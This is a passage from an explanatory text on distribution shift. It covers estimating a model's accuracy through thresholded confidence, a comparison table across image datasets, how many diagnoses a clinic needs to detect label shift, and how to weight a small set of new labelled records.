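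### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a practical estimate, average thresholded confidence. It takes three steps:

1. Measure the model's error rate on held-out examples from the training distribution.
2. Find the confidence threshold for which the share of those examples below it equals the error rate.
3. Estimate the error rate in use as the share of new inputs whose confidence is below the same threshold.

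Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 held-out examples wrong, and its confidence is below 70% on 100 of the 1,000. These need not be the same 100. If its confidence is below 70% on 250 of 1,000 new inputs, its estimated accuracy on them is 75%. Confidence can be the highest class probability or a score based on the entropy of all the class probabilities.

The table shows the average distance, in percentage points, between each of three estimates and the true accuracy. The first uses the model's average confidence, and the second uses how often two separately trained models agree. All three used networks calibrated on the original data.

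| Shift | Average confidence | Agreement of two models | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New versions of ImageNet | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Animal photographs, same kinds of animal | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animal photographs, new kinds of animal | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

In the last row, the classes stay the same but contain kinds of animal that were absent from training, so the inputs lie outside the support of the training distribution. Thresholded confidence was still the best of the three methods, but its average error of 11 points is too large for many decisions.

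Garg and colleagues' theory shows why the method can handle some frequency shifts. They analyse a linear classifier with one reliable feature, such as an animal's shape, and one shortcut, such as its background. If only the share of animals on their usual background changes, the threshold stays correct and the estimate approaches the true accuracy as the samples grow. If the shapes within each class change, the estimate can be wrong; for example, it is too high if the animals with the clearest shapes disappear. For the undetectable variant, any method that uses only the test results must give the same estimate whether the true accuracy is 90% or 51.6%.

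### How many labels would be enough

Diagnosing a few patients can be enough to show whether only prevalence has changed, which test results alone cannot show, however many there are. The most informative patients to diagnose are often those who test negative, because almost none of them should be sick if only prevalence has changed. The table assumes that specificity is still 90%. Its last column gives the number of patients with negative results that a clinic would have to diagnose to distinguish each case from label shift, with less than a 10% chance of a mistake in either direction.

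| True prevalence | Sensitivity | Cleared patients who are sick | Diagnoses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (label shift) | 90% | 0.2% | – |
| 3% | 63% | 1.2% | About 430 |
| 10% | 26% | 8.4% | 27 |
| 50% | 13.2% | 49.1% | 4 |

The number is small when the mistake would be disastrous and large when the two explanations are nearly the same. If specificity may have changed too, the clinic should also diagnose some of the people who test positive.

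Labeling randomly chosen examples is better for measuring average accuracy. With 400 of them, the margin of error in measuring a model that is 90% accurate is about 3 points. But a group that makes up 5% of the data would supply only about 20 of those examples, and its margin would be about 13 points even if the model were just as accurate on it. Developers who can identify the groups should therefore sample each one separately.

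Labels can also improve the model. Liu and colleagues started with 20,000 training records from California and added 250 from Puerto Rico. The new records improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more when they came from the groups whose relation had changed most than when they were chosen at random. However, this approach needed more than 250 labels in total, because finding those groups also required labelled records from Puerto Rico. Labelled data from the new setting also helped the researchers choose better hyperparameters for DRO and for decision trees.

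If every record in that experiment counted equally, the 250 new ones would have only 1.2% of the total weight in training. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) shows how to balance the error on old examples against the error on new ones. The best balance depends on how different the two distributions are, how many examples there are from each and how flexible the model is. Giving the new records more weight reduces the bias from an outdated relation, but makes the model more sensitive to chance differences among a few hundred people.
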